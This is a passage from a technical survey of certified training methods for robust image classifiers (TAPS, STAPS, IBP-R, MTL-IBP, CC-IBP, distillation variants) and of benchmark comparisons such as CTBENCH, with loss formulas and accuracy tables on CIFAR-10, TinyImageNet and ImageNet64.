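| 1 | 97.9% | 93.8% | 93.4% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 97.9% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 98.3% | 94.4% | 93.0% | 15.7 |
| 20 | 98.8% | 94.3% | 82.7% | 73.7 |
| TAPS loss only | 98.5% | 94.5% | 17.5% | 817 |

The last two rows cover only the part of the test set that MN-BaB could process in two days. With the TAPS loss alone, the network is probably as robust as the others, but the verifier can rarely prove it. A training loss therefore has to both estimate the worst case well and keep the intervals narrow enough for the verifier.

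The best position for the cut depends on the radius, much as the best $\lambda$ does for SABR. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, moving the cut towards the input kept raising standard accuracy, and over much of the range it also raised certified accuracy. At 8/255, certified accuracy was highest with only one ReLU layer after the cut, so almost the whole network used Box propagation.

### STAPS

SABR narrows the box at the input, but the box still grows exponentially on its way through the network. Mao and colleagues argue that SABR therefore regularises the early layers too little and the late ones too much, whereas TAPS weakens the regularisation only in the late layers. STAPS combines the two. It propagates SABR's small box through the first part of the network, runs the TAPS attacks on the second part, and also uses the small box in the IBP factor of the loss. The published results for CNN7, as standard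 and certified accuracy, were:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.8% / 52.9% | 48.9% / 35.0% | 25.9% / 17.9% |
| SABR | 79.2% / 62.8% | 52.4% / 35.1% | 28.9% / 20.5% |
| TAPS | 75.1% / 61.6% | 49.8% / 35.1% | 28.3% / 20.8% |
| STAPS | 79.8% / 63.0% | 52.8% / 34.7% | 29.0% / 22.2% |

TAPS improves on IBP in every column, which confirms that a training method can reduce interval error without shrinking the input box. On CIFAR-10, however, SABR has higher standard accuracy than TAPS at both radii and equal or higher certified accuracy. STAPS's certified accuracy is 1.7 points higher than SABR's on TinyImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it is only 0.1 points higher at 2/255 and is 0.5 points lower at 8/255.

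### IBP-R

IBP-R, a method from 2022, keeps adversarial training as the main loss and uses intervals only for a penalty. The attack searches a region larger than the perturbation region. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* gives the loss as

$$L(f_\theta(x_{\mathrm{adv}}),t)+\gamma\,A(x),$$

where $A(x)$ is the area of the network's relaxations and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

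If the input interval $[l,u]$ of a ReLU contains zero, the smallest convex shape around the ReLU curve is a triangle with area $\tfrac12 u\,|l|$. The area is 1.5 for $[-1,3]$ and 0.15 for $[-0.1,3]$. It is zero for $[1,5]$, because a stable ReLU needs no relaxation. A penalty on this area acts only on unstable units, which are the ones that branch and bound has to split, whereas IBP training penalises the width that reaches the output even if every unit is stable.

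This helps explain why IBP-R certified more images than SABR on the four-layer network at 2/255, despite its much lower tightness. At 8/255, IBP-R certified fewer than either SABR or IBP, so a light penalty seems to leave too much work for the verifier at that radius.

### Mixing adversarial and IBP losses

De Palma and colleagues asked whether elaborate constructions are needed at all. They took the two quantities that every method in this group combines, the loss at an adversarial example and the IBP loss over the full region, and simply averaged them. Write $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$ for these losses and $\alpha$ for a weight between 0 and 1. MTL-IBP (for multi-task learning) averages the losses themselves:

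$$L_{\mathrm{MTL}}=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{adv}}+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}.$$

Exp-IBP averages their logarithms, which amounts to

$$L_{\mathrm{Exp}}=L_{\mathrm{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

CC-IBP (for convex combination) averages one step earlier. If $d_i$ is the logit difference $y_i-y_t$ at the adversarial example and $u_i$ its Box upper bound over the full region, then

$$L_{\mathrm{CC}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne t}e^{(1-\alpha)d_i+\alpha u_i}\Big).$$

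The three losses can differ a lot. Suppose the adversarial loss is 0.5, the IBP loss is 20 and $\alpha=0.1$. MTL-IBP gives $0.45+2=2.45$, and Exp-IBP gives $0.5^{0.9}\cdot 20^{0.1}\approx 0.72$. With two classes, the adversarial and IBP losses correspond to logit differences of −0.43 and 20. CC-IBP takes the weighted average of these differences, 1.61, which gives a loss of 1.79. The MTL-IBP loss is never below the CC-IBP loss, because cross-entropy is convex, and never below the Exp-IBP loss, because a weighted geometric mean can't exceed the arithmetic mean with the same weights.

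MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP also respond differently to the IBP loss. In the example, lowering it from 20 to 19 reduces the MTL-IBP loss by 0.1 but the Exp-IBP loss by only 0.004. Exp-IBP responds to relative changes, so a very high IBP loss can't dominate the adversarial part. Exp-IBP therefore needs a larger $\alpha$ for the same effect. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best trade-offs were near $\alpha=0.1$ for Exp-IBP and 0.01 for CC-IBP, and lower still for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, all three did best around 0.5.

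CC-IBP is closely related to SABR. Consider a network in which no ReLU switches, so that each logit difference is a linear function $g$, and an adversarial example at a corner of the perturbation region. The centre of SABR's small box is then $(1-\lambda)x_{\mathrm{adv}}+\lambda x$. If $R$ is the Box radius of the output over the full region, the small box has output radius $\lambda R$, and its upper bound is

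$$(1-\lambda)\,g(x_{\mathrm{adv}})+\lambda\,\big(g(x)+R\big).$$

The last bracket is the Box bound $u$ over the full region, so this equals the CC-IBP value with $\alpha=\lambda$. The two methods differ only when ReLUs switch. When the switches make the box grow faster than linearly, the bound on a small box is lower than the corresponding average, so CC-IBP needs a smaller $\alpha$ than SABR's $\lambda$. The tuned values are consistent with this, since the published $\lambda$ is 0.1 at 2/255 and 0.7 at 8/255, while CC-IBP's $\alpha$ is about 0.01 and 0.5.

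### Expressive losses

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses $L_\alpha$ expressive if it meets three conditions:

- $L_\alpha$ always lies between the adversarial loss and the IBP loss.
- $L_\alpha$ is continuous in $\alpha$ and never falls as $\alpha$ rises.
- $L_0$ is the adversarial loss and $L_1$ is the IBP loss.

SABR meets all three conditions with $\alpha=\lambda$. The small box is the adversarial example at $\lambda=0$ and the full region at $\lambda=1$. In between, each box contains all the smaller ones. For example, if a pixel has value 100/255 and the attack ends at 108/255, the interval is $[106.4,108]/255$ at $\lambda=0.1$, $[96.8,108]/255$ at 0.7 and $[92,108]/255$ at 1. Under the Box rules, enlarging the input box never narrows the output bounds, so no $u_i$ decreases as $\lambda$ grows. Cross-entropy increases with every $u_i$, so the loss never decreases either.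 The Box rules are also continuous, so the loss is continuous in $\lambda$.

De Palma and colleagues hypothesise that expressivity, rather than the particular formula, explains why recent methods do well. As evidence, they trained CNN7 with the three averaged losses. ImageNet64 is ImageNet with its photographs reduced to 64×64 pixels. The entries are standard and certified accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet64, 1/255 |
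|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 80.1% / 63.8% | 53.7% / 35.3% | 38.6% / 26.4% | 19.6% / 11.9% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.1% / 63.2% | 53.4% / 35.4% | 37.6% / 26.1% | 20.2% / 12.1% |
| Exp-IBP | 80.6% / 61.7% | 54.0% / 35.0% | 38.7% / 26.2% | 22.7% / 13.3% |

On CIFAR-10, these numbers are close to those of SABR and STAPS. On TinyImageNet, they were far above anything published before, but SABR reached a similar level when De Palma and colleagues tuned it themselves. Exp-IBP's lead on ImageNet64 may be an artefact, because to save computation they ran branch and bound only on networks with $\alpha$ of at least 0.05, a range that suits Exp-IBP better than the other two.

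The similar results support the part of the hypothesis that says the exact formula matters little among expressive losses, but they don't show that a loss has to be expressive. IBP-R is a useful test of this because its loss isn't expressive, as no value of $\gamma$ turns it into the IBP loss. In repeated runs with a common set-up in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, IBP-R certified 60.8% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 63.5% for SABR. On TinyImageNet, IBP-R certified 26.0% and SABR 26.5%, a difference within the range of random variation. Expressiveness may therefore matter mainly at large radii, where training needs to move much closer to the IBP loss.

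An expressive loss isn't sufficient either, because the training procedure also matters. Fan and Li had already tried the MTL-IBP average with $\alpha=0.5$ in 2021, in a staged procedure like COLT's. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Box certified 26.2% of the images for their network. MTL-IBP with the same $\alpha$ reached 34.6%. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to the staged procedure and to their own use of Shi and colleagues' initialisation and penalty terms.

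### Training for accuracy under attack

Certified training has a reputation for lowering empirical robustness, which is accuracy under attack. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same losses could raise it. They mainly studied catastrophic overfitting, a failure of adversarial training with one-step attacks. The network's accuracy under PGD suddenly drops, often to near 0%, while it still resists the one-step attack it trains on. Training with multi-step attacks usually avoids this but takes more computation.

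De Palma and colleagues first used PreActResNet18, a residual network much deeper than CNN7, with a short training schedule that doesn't raise $\epsilon$ gradually. Even with Shi and colleagues' initialisation, its IBP loss at the start of training is more than $10^{10}$ times that of CNN7. The losses no longer behave alike in this setting. When each was tuned for Box certification on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Exp-IBP certified almost 20% of the validation images. MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and SABR certified practically none, even though all three gradually increased $\alpha$ (or $\lambda$) and the radius of the propagated box.

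For example, with an adversarial loss of 0.5, an IBP loss of two million and $\alpha=0.1$, the MTL-IBP loss is about 200,000, which makes training unstable. Lowering $\alpha$ to $10^{-6}$ reduces it to 2.5, but once the IBP loss has fallen to 20, it contributes only 0.00002 to the total, so training stops narrowing the intervals. The Exp-IBP loss with $\alpha=0.1$ starts at 2.3 and keeps responding to relative changes in the IBP loss. On small artificial networks, CC-IBP behaved almost identically to MTL-IBP, and the SABR loss grew in the same way.

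De Palma and colleagues also had to change SABR, centring its small box on the attack's result instead of moving the box inward. The one-step attack in these experiments, N-FGSM, starts from strong random noise and can end outside the perturbation region, so moving the box inward would have kept the loss from approaching the adversarial loss at small $\lambda$.

They also introduced ForwAbs, a cheaper penalty. It pushes the input widths through the absolute weight matrices and ignores the ReLUs, so it adds the sum of the entries of

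$$2\epsilon\,|W_n|\cdots|W_1|\,\mathbf 1$$

to the adversarial loss, multiplied by a small factor. Here $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The result is the Box width of the corresponding linear network, and computing it takes one forward pass instead of two.

On PreActResNet18 and CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and ForwAbs all prevented catastrophic overfitting. At 24/255, they were more robust than PGD training with five steps (PGD-5) and took less time. MTL-IBP was less reliable on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where it caused catastrophic overfitting at 12/255 although N-FGSM alone had none. De Palma and colleagues left it out of their later experiments, which included CNN7 with a longer schedule. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, as an average over five runs:

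| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.8% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.4% | 20.7% | 14.8% | 3.3% |
| ForwAbs | 37.9% | 17.6% | 14.4% | 4.3% |
| IBP | 29.4% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 3.8% |
| PGD-5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| PGD-10 | 40.1% | 21.1% | 15.1% | 6.2% |

On CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and above, plain IBP training had the highest average, even though it uses no attack. So at very large radii, the strong regularisation of the full box can help real robustness as well as provability. At 8/255, however, IBP scored almost 8 points lower than PGD-5. On CIFAR-100, neither IBP nor the mixed losses matched multi-step adversarial training, so the benefit seems limited to easier datasets and shallow networks.

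### Distilling features from a robust teacher

All the losses so far use only the labels as targets. Two papers from 2026 add distillation from an adversarially trained teacher, which is accurate and robust but almost impossible to certify. Both papers use the same CNN7 architecture for teacher and student.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* distils the features, which are the values that enter the last linear layer. Its main method, CC-Dist, builds on CC-IBP and not on a small box. Let $h_i$ be the student's feature $i$ at the adversarial example, $[l_i,u_i]$ its Box interval over the full region, and $t_i$ the teacher's feature on the unaltered image. CC-Dist first shrinks the interval towards $h_i$:

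$$\underline h_i=(1-\alpha)h_i+\alpha l_i,\qquad \overline h_i=(1-\alpha)h_i+\alpha u_i .$$

It then adds the squared distance from the teacher's feature to the farther end of this interval, summed over all features, to the CC-IBP loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{CC}}+\beta\sum_i\max\big\{(\underline h_i-t_i)^2,\;(\overline h_i-t_i)^2\big\}.$$

The weight $\beta$ is 5 divided by the number of features. For a teacher feature of 2, a student feature of 1.5 and a Box interval of $[0,4]$, the shrunken interval at $\alpha=0.1$ is $[1.35,1.75]$ and the distance term is 0.42. At $\alpha=1$ the distance term would be 4, nearly all of it due to the interval's width. The last layer is linear, so CC-IBP's averaged logit differences can be computed from the same shrunken intervals, and one $\alpha$ controls both parts of the loss.

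The paper applies the same idea to other losses, including SABR (as SABR-Dist). The results are averages over six runs for CC-IBP and four for the others:

| Setting | Base loss | Standard, without teacher | Standard, with teacher | Certified, without teacher | Certified, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.8% | 81.6% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| | SABR | 79.4% | 81.2% | 63.5% | 64.3% |
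| | MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 81.7% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.1% | 55.2% | 34.9% | 35.1% |
| | SABR | 52.3% | 53.1% | 35.2% | 35.1% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.2% | 54.9% | 35.1% | 35.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.3% | 43.9% | 26.5% | 27.6% |
| | SABR | 41.1% | 43.9% | 26.5% | 27.3% |
| | MTL-IBP | 41.2% | 43.9% | 26.4% | 27.3% |

At the two small radii, the teacher adds about 2 to 3 points of standard accuracy and about 1 point of certified accuracy, regardless of which loss it is added to. The certified gains exceed the 95% confidence intervals for CC-IBP and MTL-IBP but not for SABR. At 8/255, certified accuracy doesn't change measurably. On ImageNet64, CC-Dist raises standard accuracy from 26.4% to 28.6% and certified accuracy from 13.6% to 14.1%.

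The teachers are poor certified networks. At 2/255, the CIFAR-10 teacher had 88.2% standard accuracy, but branch and bound certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images, compared with 64.4% for the student. Teachers trained without attacks produced worse students, so the benefit comes from the teacher's robust features as well as its accuracy.

### Distilling output probabilities

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* transfers the teacher's class probabilities instead. Its method, AD-CERT, is a convex combination in the style of MTL-IBP, also without a small box:

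$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\mathrm{teacher}}(x)\,\big\|\,P_{\mathrm{student}}(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so minimising it trains the student to match, on the attacked image, the teacher's probabilities on the unaltered one.

For a fixed adversarial example, this term has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label. Cross-entropy with an ordinary label keeps falling as the margin between the correct logit and the others grows, whereas the distillation term is lowest at a finite margin. If the teacher assigns 0.8 to the correct class and 0.1 to another, the margin between those two is $\ln 8\approx 2.1$. A finite target may suit interval bounds, because the simplest way to increase a margin is to use larger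 weights, which also widen the intervals. AD-CERT is not an expressive loss, since at $\alpha=0$ it doesn't equal the adversarial loss.

Distillation transfers robustness only if the student is trained on attacked images. In a CIFAR-10 test at 2/255 without the IBP term, accuracy under AutoAttack was 72.4% for the teacher, 30.7% for a student trained to match it only on unaltered images, and 73.6% for a student trained to match it on attacked images.

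The paper compares AD-CERT with CC-Dist twice, first with published results and then with both methods retrained using the same teacher, software and verifier. The entries are standard and certified accuracy.

| Setting | AD-CERT, main result | CC-Dist, published | AD-CERT, common set-up | CC-Dist, common set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.2% / 65.1% | 81.6% / 64.6% | 79.2% / 65.2% | 81.0% / 59.8% |
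| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.7% / 35.8% | 55.1% / 35.5% | 53.5% / 35.6% | 54.3% / 34.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.1% / 28.2% | 43.8% / 27.9% | 41.4% / 27.7% | 43.8% / 23.6% |

In every row, AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy and CC-Dist has higher standard accuracy. The published certified accuracies differ by at most half a point, and the papers used different verifiers. In the common set-up, the gap in certified accuracy grows to 5.4 points at 2/255, mostly because CC-Dist scores almost 5 points lower than in its own paper. The common set-up used the settings chosen for AD-CERT, and the paper reporting it identifies the teacher as the main remaining difference from the original CC-Dist runs. It also acknowledges that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap.

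## Benchmark results and how far they can be trusted

The published accuracy of a certified training method depends on the method and on how well its authors tuned it, which verifier they used and which training run they reported. In SABR's original results, training on small boxes beat IBP training on every benchmark. In two later evaluations that tuned the older methods as carefully as the newer ones, small boxes still had a large advantage at small radii, but almost no advantage in certified accuracy at large radii.

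### SABR's original results

Müller and colleagues compared SABR with the best published results of earlier methods. The entries are standard and certified accuracy.

| Setting | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.8% / 98.0% | 98.8% / 97.8% | 99.2% / 98.2% | 99.0% / 98.1% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.7% / 93.1% | 98.2% / 93.0% | 98.8% / 93.4% | 98.5% / 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.8% / 52.9% | 71.5% / 54.0% | 79.2% / 62.8% | 67.7% / 56.9% |
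| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.9% / 35.0% | 46.3% / 33.4% | 52.4% / 35.1% | 54.8% / 40.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.9% / 17.9% | 25.6% / 17.9% | 28.9% / 20.5% | 25.7% / 18.2% |

On CIFAR-10, SABR's certified accuracy was 10 points higher than IBP's at 2/255, but only 0.2 points higher at 8/255. The best earlier method at 2/255 was IBP-R, which had certified 62.0%, so SABR improved on the previous best result by 0.9 points. But IBP-R did poorly at 8/255, and SABR was the first of these methods to do well at both radii.

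The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the older methods, because Müller and colleagues certified their own networks with MN-BaB but copied the other results from earlier papers, which had used other verifiers. Papers in this field also tended to train with three random seeds and report the best result, according to Mao, Balauca and Vechev.

### Methods outside the IBP family

SortNet gets its robustness from its architecture, which limits how much the output can change when the input changes. In the simplest network of this kind, changing every pixel by at most $\epsilon$ changes each logit by at most $\epsilon$. If the correct logit exceeds every other one by more than $2\epsilon$, no allowed change can alter the prediction, so a single pass through the network is enough to prove that the prediction is robust.

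At 8/255, SortNet has higher standard accuracy than SABR, and its certified accuracy is 5.3 points higher. At 2/255, its certified accuracy is 5.9 points lower. Müller and colleagues add that architectures like SortNet protect against only one kind of perturbation at a time.

SortNet's result shows that the task's limit is above the 35% that IBP-based methods reach at 8/255. Results from adversarial training also suggest this. Mao, Balauca and Vechev trained CNN7 with EDAC, an advanced adversarial method, and the network classified 42.5% of the test images correctly under attack at 8/255. None of their certifiably trained networks exceeded 36.1%.

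Randomised smoothing, another alternative, classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Mao, Balauca and Vechev quote best certified accuracies of 52.0% at 2/255 and 14.6% at 8/255 for a recent version, well below those of IBP-based methods.

### CTBENCH

Mao, Balauca and Vechev built CTBENCH to compare certified training methods under equal conditions. They implemented six methods in one library, trained CNN7 with each on a common schedule using one fixed random seed, and certified every network with MN-BaB, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

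For batch normalisation, CTBENCH uses the current batch's statistics throughout a training step, including the PGD attack, for which SABR had originally used running averages. The researchers then ran a grid search over settings such as the $\ell_1$ penalty, the training radius and the weight of the ordinary loss, mainly to raise certified accuracy. Their results, again as standard and certified accuracy, were:

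| Setting | IBP | SABR | TAPS | STAPS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9% / 98.3% | 99.1% / 98.4% | 99.2% / 98.5% | 99.1% / 98.5% | 99.2% / 98.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.5% / 93.8% | 98.7% / 93.7% | 98.6% / 94.0% | 98.7% / 93.6% | 98.7% / 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.5% / 56.0% | 77.9% / 63.6% | 74.4% / 61.3% | 77.1% / 64.2% | 78.8% / 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.5% / 35.3% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 50.0% / 35.3% | 51.5% / 35.1% | 54.3% / 35.4% |
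| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.8% / 19.8% | 30.6% / 21.0% | 28.6% / 21.6% | 30.6% / 22.3% | 36.0% / 27.7% |

SABR's lead over IBP in certified accuracy shrank in every setting, while its lead in standard accuracy shrank in three and grew in two. In percentage points, the leads were:

| Setting | Standard, original | Standard, CTBENCH | Certified, original | CTBENCH, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
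| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

At 8/255, SABR's remaining lead over IBP in certified accuracy is much smaller than the random variation between seeds. Averaged over three seeds, certified accuracy was 34.97% for SABR and 34.99% for IBP, with standard deviations of 0.62 and 0.28 points. At 2/255, SABR's average lead was 8.3 points, far more than the variation between seeds.

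The gap between IBP and SABR at 2/255 shrank mostly because IBP's certified accuracy rose by 3.1 points, compared with 0.8 for SABR. A stronger verifier probably explains part of IBP's gain, since Box alone certified 54.2% on the new IBP-trained network and MN-BaB certified 56.0%. Minor training settings such as the $\ell_1$ penalty matter about as much. IBP certified 55.5% at 2/255 without the penalty and 54.1% with a penalty five times the best one.

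On MNIST at 0.3, Mao, Balauca and Vechev partly separated the effect of the code from that of tuning. With the published settings, IBP reached 93.18% certified accuracy in their library, almost the same as the published 93.10%. Tuning raised this to 93.80%, so nearly all of the improvement came from better settings.

CTBENCH tuned SABR less thoroughly than its conclusions suggest. Its search started from the published $\lambda$ and only increased it, if many images seemed robust but remained uncertified. The search left out smaller boxes, although a separate experiment varied $\lambda$ on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Leaving them out hardly mattered at 8/255, but on TinyImageNet the search missed most of what SABR could achieve.

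### Comparing whole trade-offs

A single configuration per method also does not show how much standard accuracy was given up for certified accuracy. In CTBENCH, SABR's certified accuracy at 2/255 rose by 0.8 points, but its standard accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared the Pareto fronts of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP.

For each method and benchmark, Kaulen and colleagues ran an automatic search three times, with 100 training runs each. The search fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the settings most likely to extend the front. It skips regions where standard or certified accuracy is too low to be of interest, for example below 40% standard or 25% certified accuracy at 8/255. They estimated certified accuracy with incomplete verifiers during the search, then certified the best configurations with αβ-CROWN.

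The table gives the standard and certified accuracy at the two ends of each method's front. The first line for each method is the configuration with the highest standard accuracy, and the second is the one with the highest certified accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 75.26% / 54.29% | 62.20% / 28.33% | 34.24% / 20.79% |
| | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 31.92% / 21.82% |
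| CROWN-IBP | 79.49% / 54.13% | 61.43% / 28.72% | 32.38% / 20.71% |
| | 76.33% / 60.94% | 49.73% / 34.78% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | 83.10% / 60.03% | 59.12% / 28.68% | 42.27% / 23.13% |
| | 79.90% / 64.49% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 81.54% / 62.82% | 58.82% / 32.55% | 39.80% / 30.45% |
| | 79.10% / 64.61% | 51.87% / 35.74% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

At the two small radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP have points on the combined front of all methods. SABR is best where standard accuracy matters most. On CIFAR-10, one SABR configuration in the middle of the front has 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP has only 62.82% certified accuracy at a slightly lower standard accuracy. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, leading SABR by only 0.12 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.8 points on TinyImageNet.

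The older methods also improved, especially CROWN-IBP, whose accuracy at 2/255 was higher than in CTBENCH by almost 4 points certified and nearly 9 points standard. But SABR still led IBP at small radii in the fair comparison. When each method uses the configuration with its highest certified accuracy, SABR certifies 8.5 points more on CIFAR-10 and 7.0 points more on TinyImageNet, where the lead is much larger than in either earlier comparison.

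At 8/255, all four methods have points on the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP are strongest at high standard accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. The differences are modest. One IBP configuration reaches 52.59% standard and 35.09% certified accuracy, compared with 54.93% and 34.96% for SABR. The methods differ even less on MNIST at 0.3, where IBP reaches 94.00% certified accuracy, MTL-IBP 93.73% and SABR 93.55%.

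Many of these differences are too small to be meaningful. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained configurations with three seeds, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points, so they treat only larger differences from earlier results as significant. Neither MTL-IBP's lead over SABR in certified accuracy at 2/255 nor IBP's lead at 8/255 is significant by that standard.

### The settings that mattered most for SABR

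Kaulen and colleagues calculated how much of the predicted variation in accuracy each setting explained. For SABR, $\lambda$ was highly important on every benchmark. The attack's settings also mattered, particularly its number of steps and search radius, and so did training with a larger $\epsilon$ than the one used for testing.

The configurations with the highest certified accuracy used smaller boxes than Müller and colleagues had:

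| Setting | Published $\lambda$ | New $\lambda$ | Training $\epsilon$ / test $\epsilon$ | Attack steps | Half-width of the box, published | Half-width of the box, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.1 | 0.029 | 1.53 | 4 | 0.2/255 | 0.09/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 5 | 5.6/255 | 4/255 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 1.78 | 8 | 0.4/255 | 0.004/255 |

The new half-widths are $\lambda$ times the training $\epsilon$. On TinyImageNet, the box is about a hundred times narrower than in the original experiments, and certified accuracy is 8.4 points higher. The published $\lambda$ of 0.4 had therefore left the network heavily over-regularised. Other settings changed too, so the smaller box may not account for the whole gain, but De Palma and colleagues had also got much better TinyImageNet results from SABR by tuning it themselves.

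The attacks in these configurations also searched a region 2.9 times as wide as the perturbation region at 2/255 and 1.3 times as wide at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues compare the effect of the wider search to that of ReLU shrinking, because both put more emphasis on the adversarial part of the loss.

Training with a larger $\epsilon$ also trades standard accuracy for certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, two SABR configurations have the same $\lambda$ of 0.012 but train at 1.14 and 1.55 times the test radius. The one with the larger radius has 4.1 points higher certified accuracy and 1.1 points lower standard accuracy. The two also differ in learning rate and $\ell_1$ penalty, which shows why tuning one setting at a time can miss good combinations.

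The search allowed $\lambda$ to vary only between 0.001 and 0.5, which excludes the published value of 0.7. This flaw affects the result at 8/255. SABR's most certifiable configuration used the upper limit, and its 34.96% is lower than the 35.34% that Mao, Balauca and Vechev reached with $\lambda=0.7$. A larger training $\epsilon$ could also widen the box, but SABR might still have done better with a wider range of $\lambda$. MTL-IBP's weight on the Box loss had the same upper limit, and its best configurations at 8/255 were also at or near it.

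### Wider networks

All of these comparisons use CNN7 at its usual width, which isn't the best size for certified training. Mao and colleagues found that widening the network raised the best certified accuracy, but deepening it did not. This fits their finding that narrow layers cause problems for interval bounds.

Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with five architectures, including a CNN7 with twice as many filters in each convolution. This wider network gave very strong trade-offs with all four training methods, but standard CNN7 networks still made up more than half of the combined front for SABR, mostly at the end with high certified accuracy. The fronts for MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP also included a five-layer network.

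The width result depends on the verifier's time limit. Kaulen and colleagues stopped verification after 300 seconds per image in this experiment, and they note that this may favour small networks. Wider networks also take more computation to train. The SABR search took about 400 hours with the wide network, compared with 227 hours with the standard one.

### Tuning on the test set

Most papers in this literature choose settings by accuracy on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep their results comparable. This inflates accuracy, because choosing the best of hundreds of training runs favours those that did well on the particular test images by luck. If a network can certify 64% of all images, the percentage it certifies in a random sample of 10,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points.

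To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for validation. They used those images to choose settings and certified the networks on the test set. At 2/255, the front was strictly worse for all four methods, and at 8/255 it was worse almost everywhere. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified training works on new images. Setting images aside may also have left fewer for training, which would explain part of the drop.

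The inflation affects absolute accuracy more than comparisons between methods, if each method is tuned a similar amount. The half-point deviation also overstates the uncertainty in comparisons on the same test images, because the methods tend to succeed on the same images. Mao, Balauca and Vechev counted how many of their six certified training methods certified each CIFAR-10 test image at 2/255. All six certified 4,311 images and none certified 2,350. If the methods had failed independently, the expected counts would have been 507 and 35.

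The choice between complete verifiers adds little uncertainty. Mao, Balauca and Vechev compared MN-BaB with OVAL, another verifier based on branch and bound. Out of 10,000 images, the two disagreed on 15 at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255.

### Regularisation at large radii

CTBENCH, by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, and the 2026 evaluation by Kaulen and colleagues seem to disagree about large radii. The CTBENCH abstract states that reducing regularisation cleverly is crucial, especially for large radii. The 2026 evaluation finds that IBP, the most strongly regularising method, remains competitive at 8/255 and that progress at that radius has stalled.

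The detailed results in CTBENCH are more qualified than its abstract. Mao, Balauca and Vechev compared one network per method, and the link between low tightness and high certified accuracy was clear only at small radii. They conclude that reducing regularisation has a larger effect when $\epsilon$ is small, and that doing so in the wrong way can hurt certified accuracy when $\epsilon$ is large, so the word "cleverly" in the abstract seems important.

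Kaulen and colleagues measured only accuracy, over many configurations of each method. Their IBP was also different. In CTBENCH, IBP training on CIFAR-10 used only the Box loss. In the 2026 search, it could use a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the Box loss:

$$\kappa\,L(f_\theta(x),t)+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}(x,t).$$

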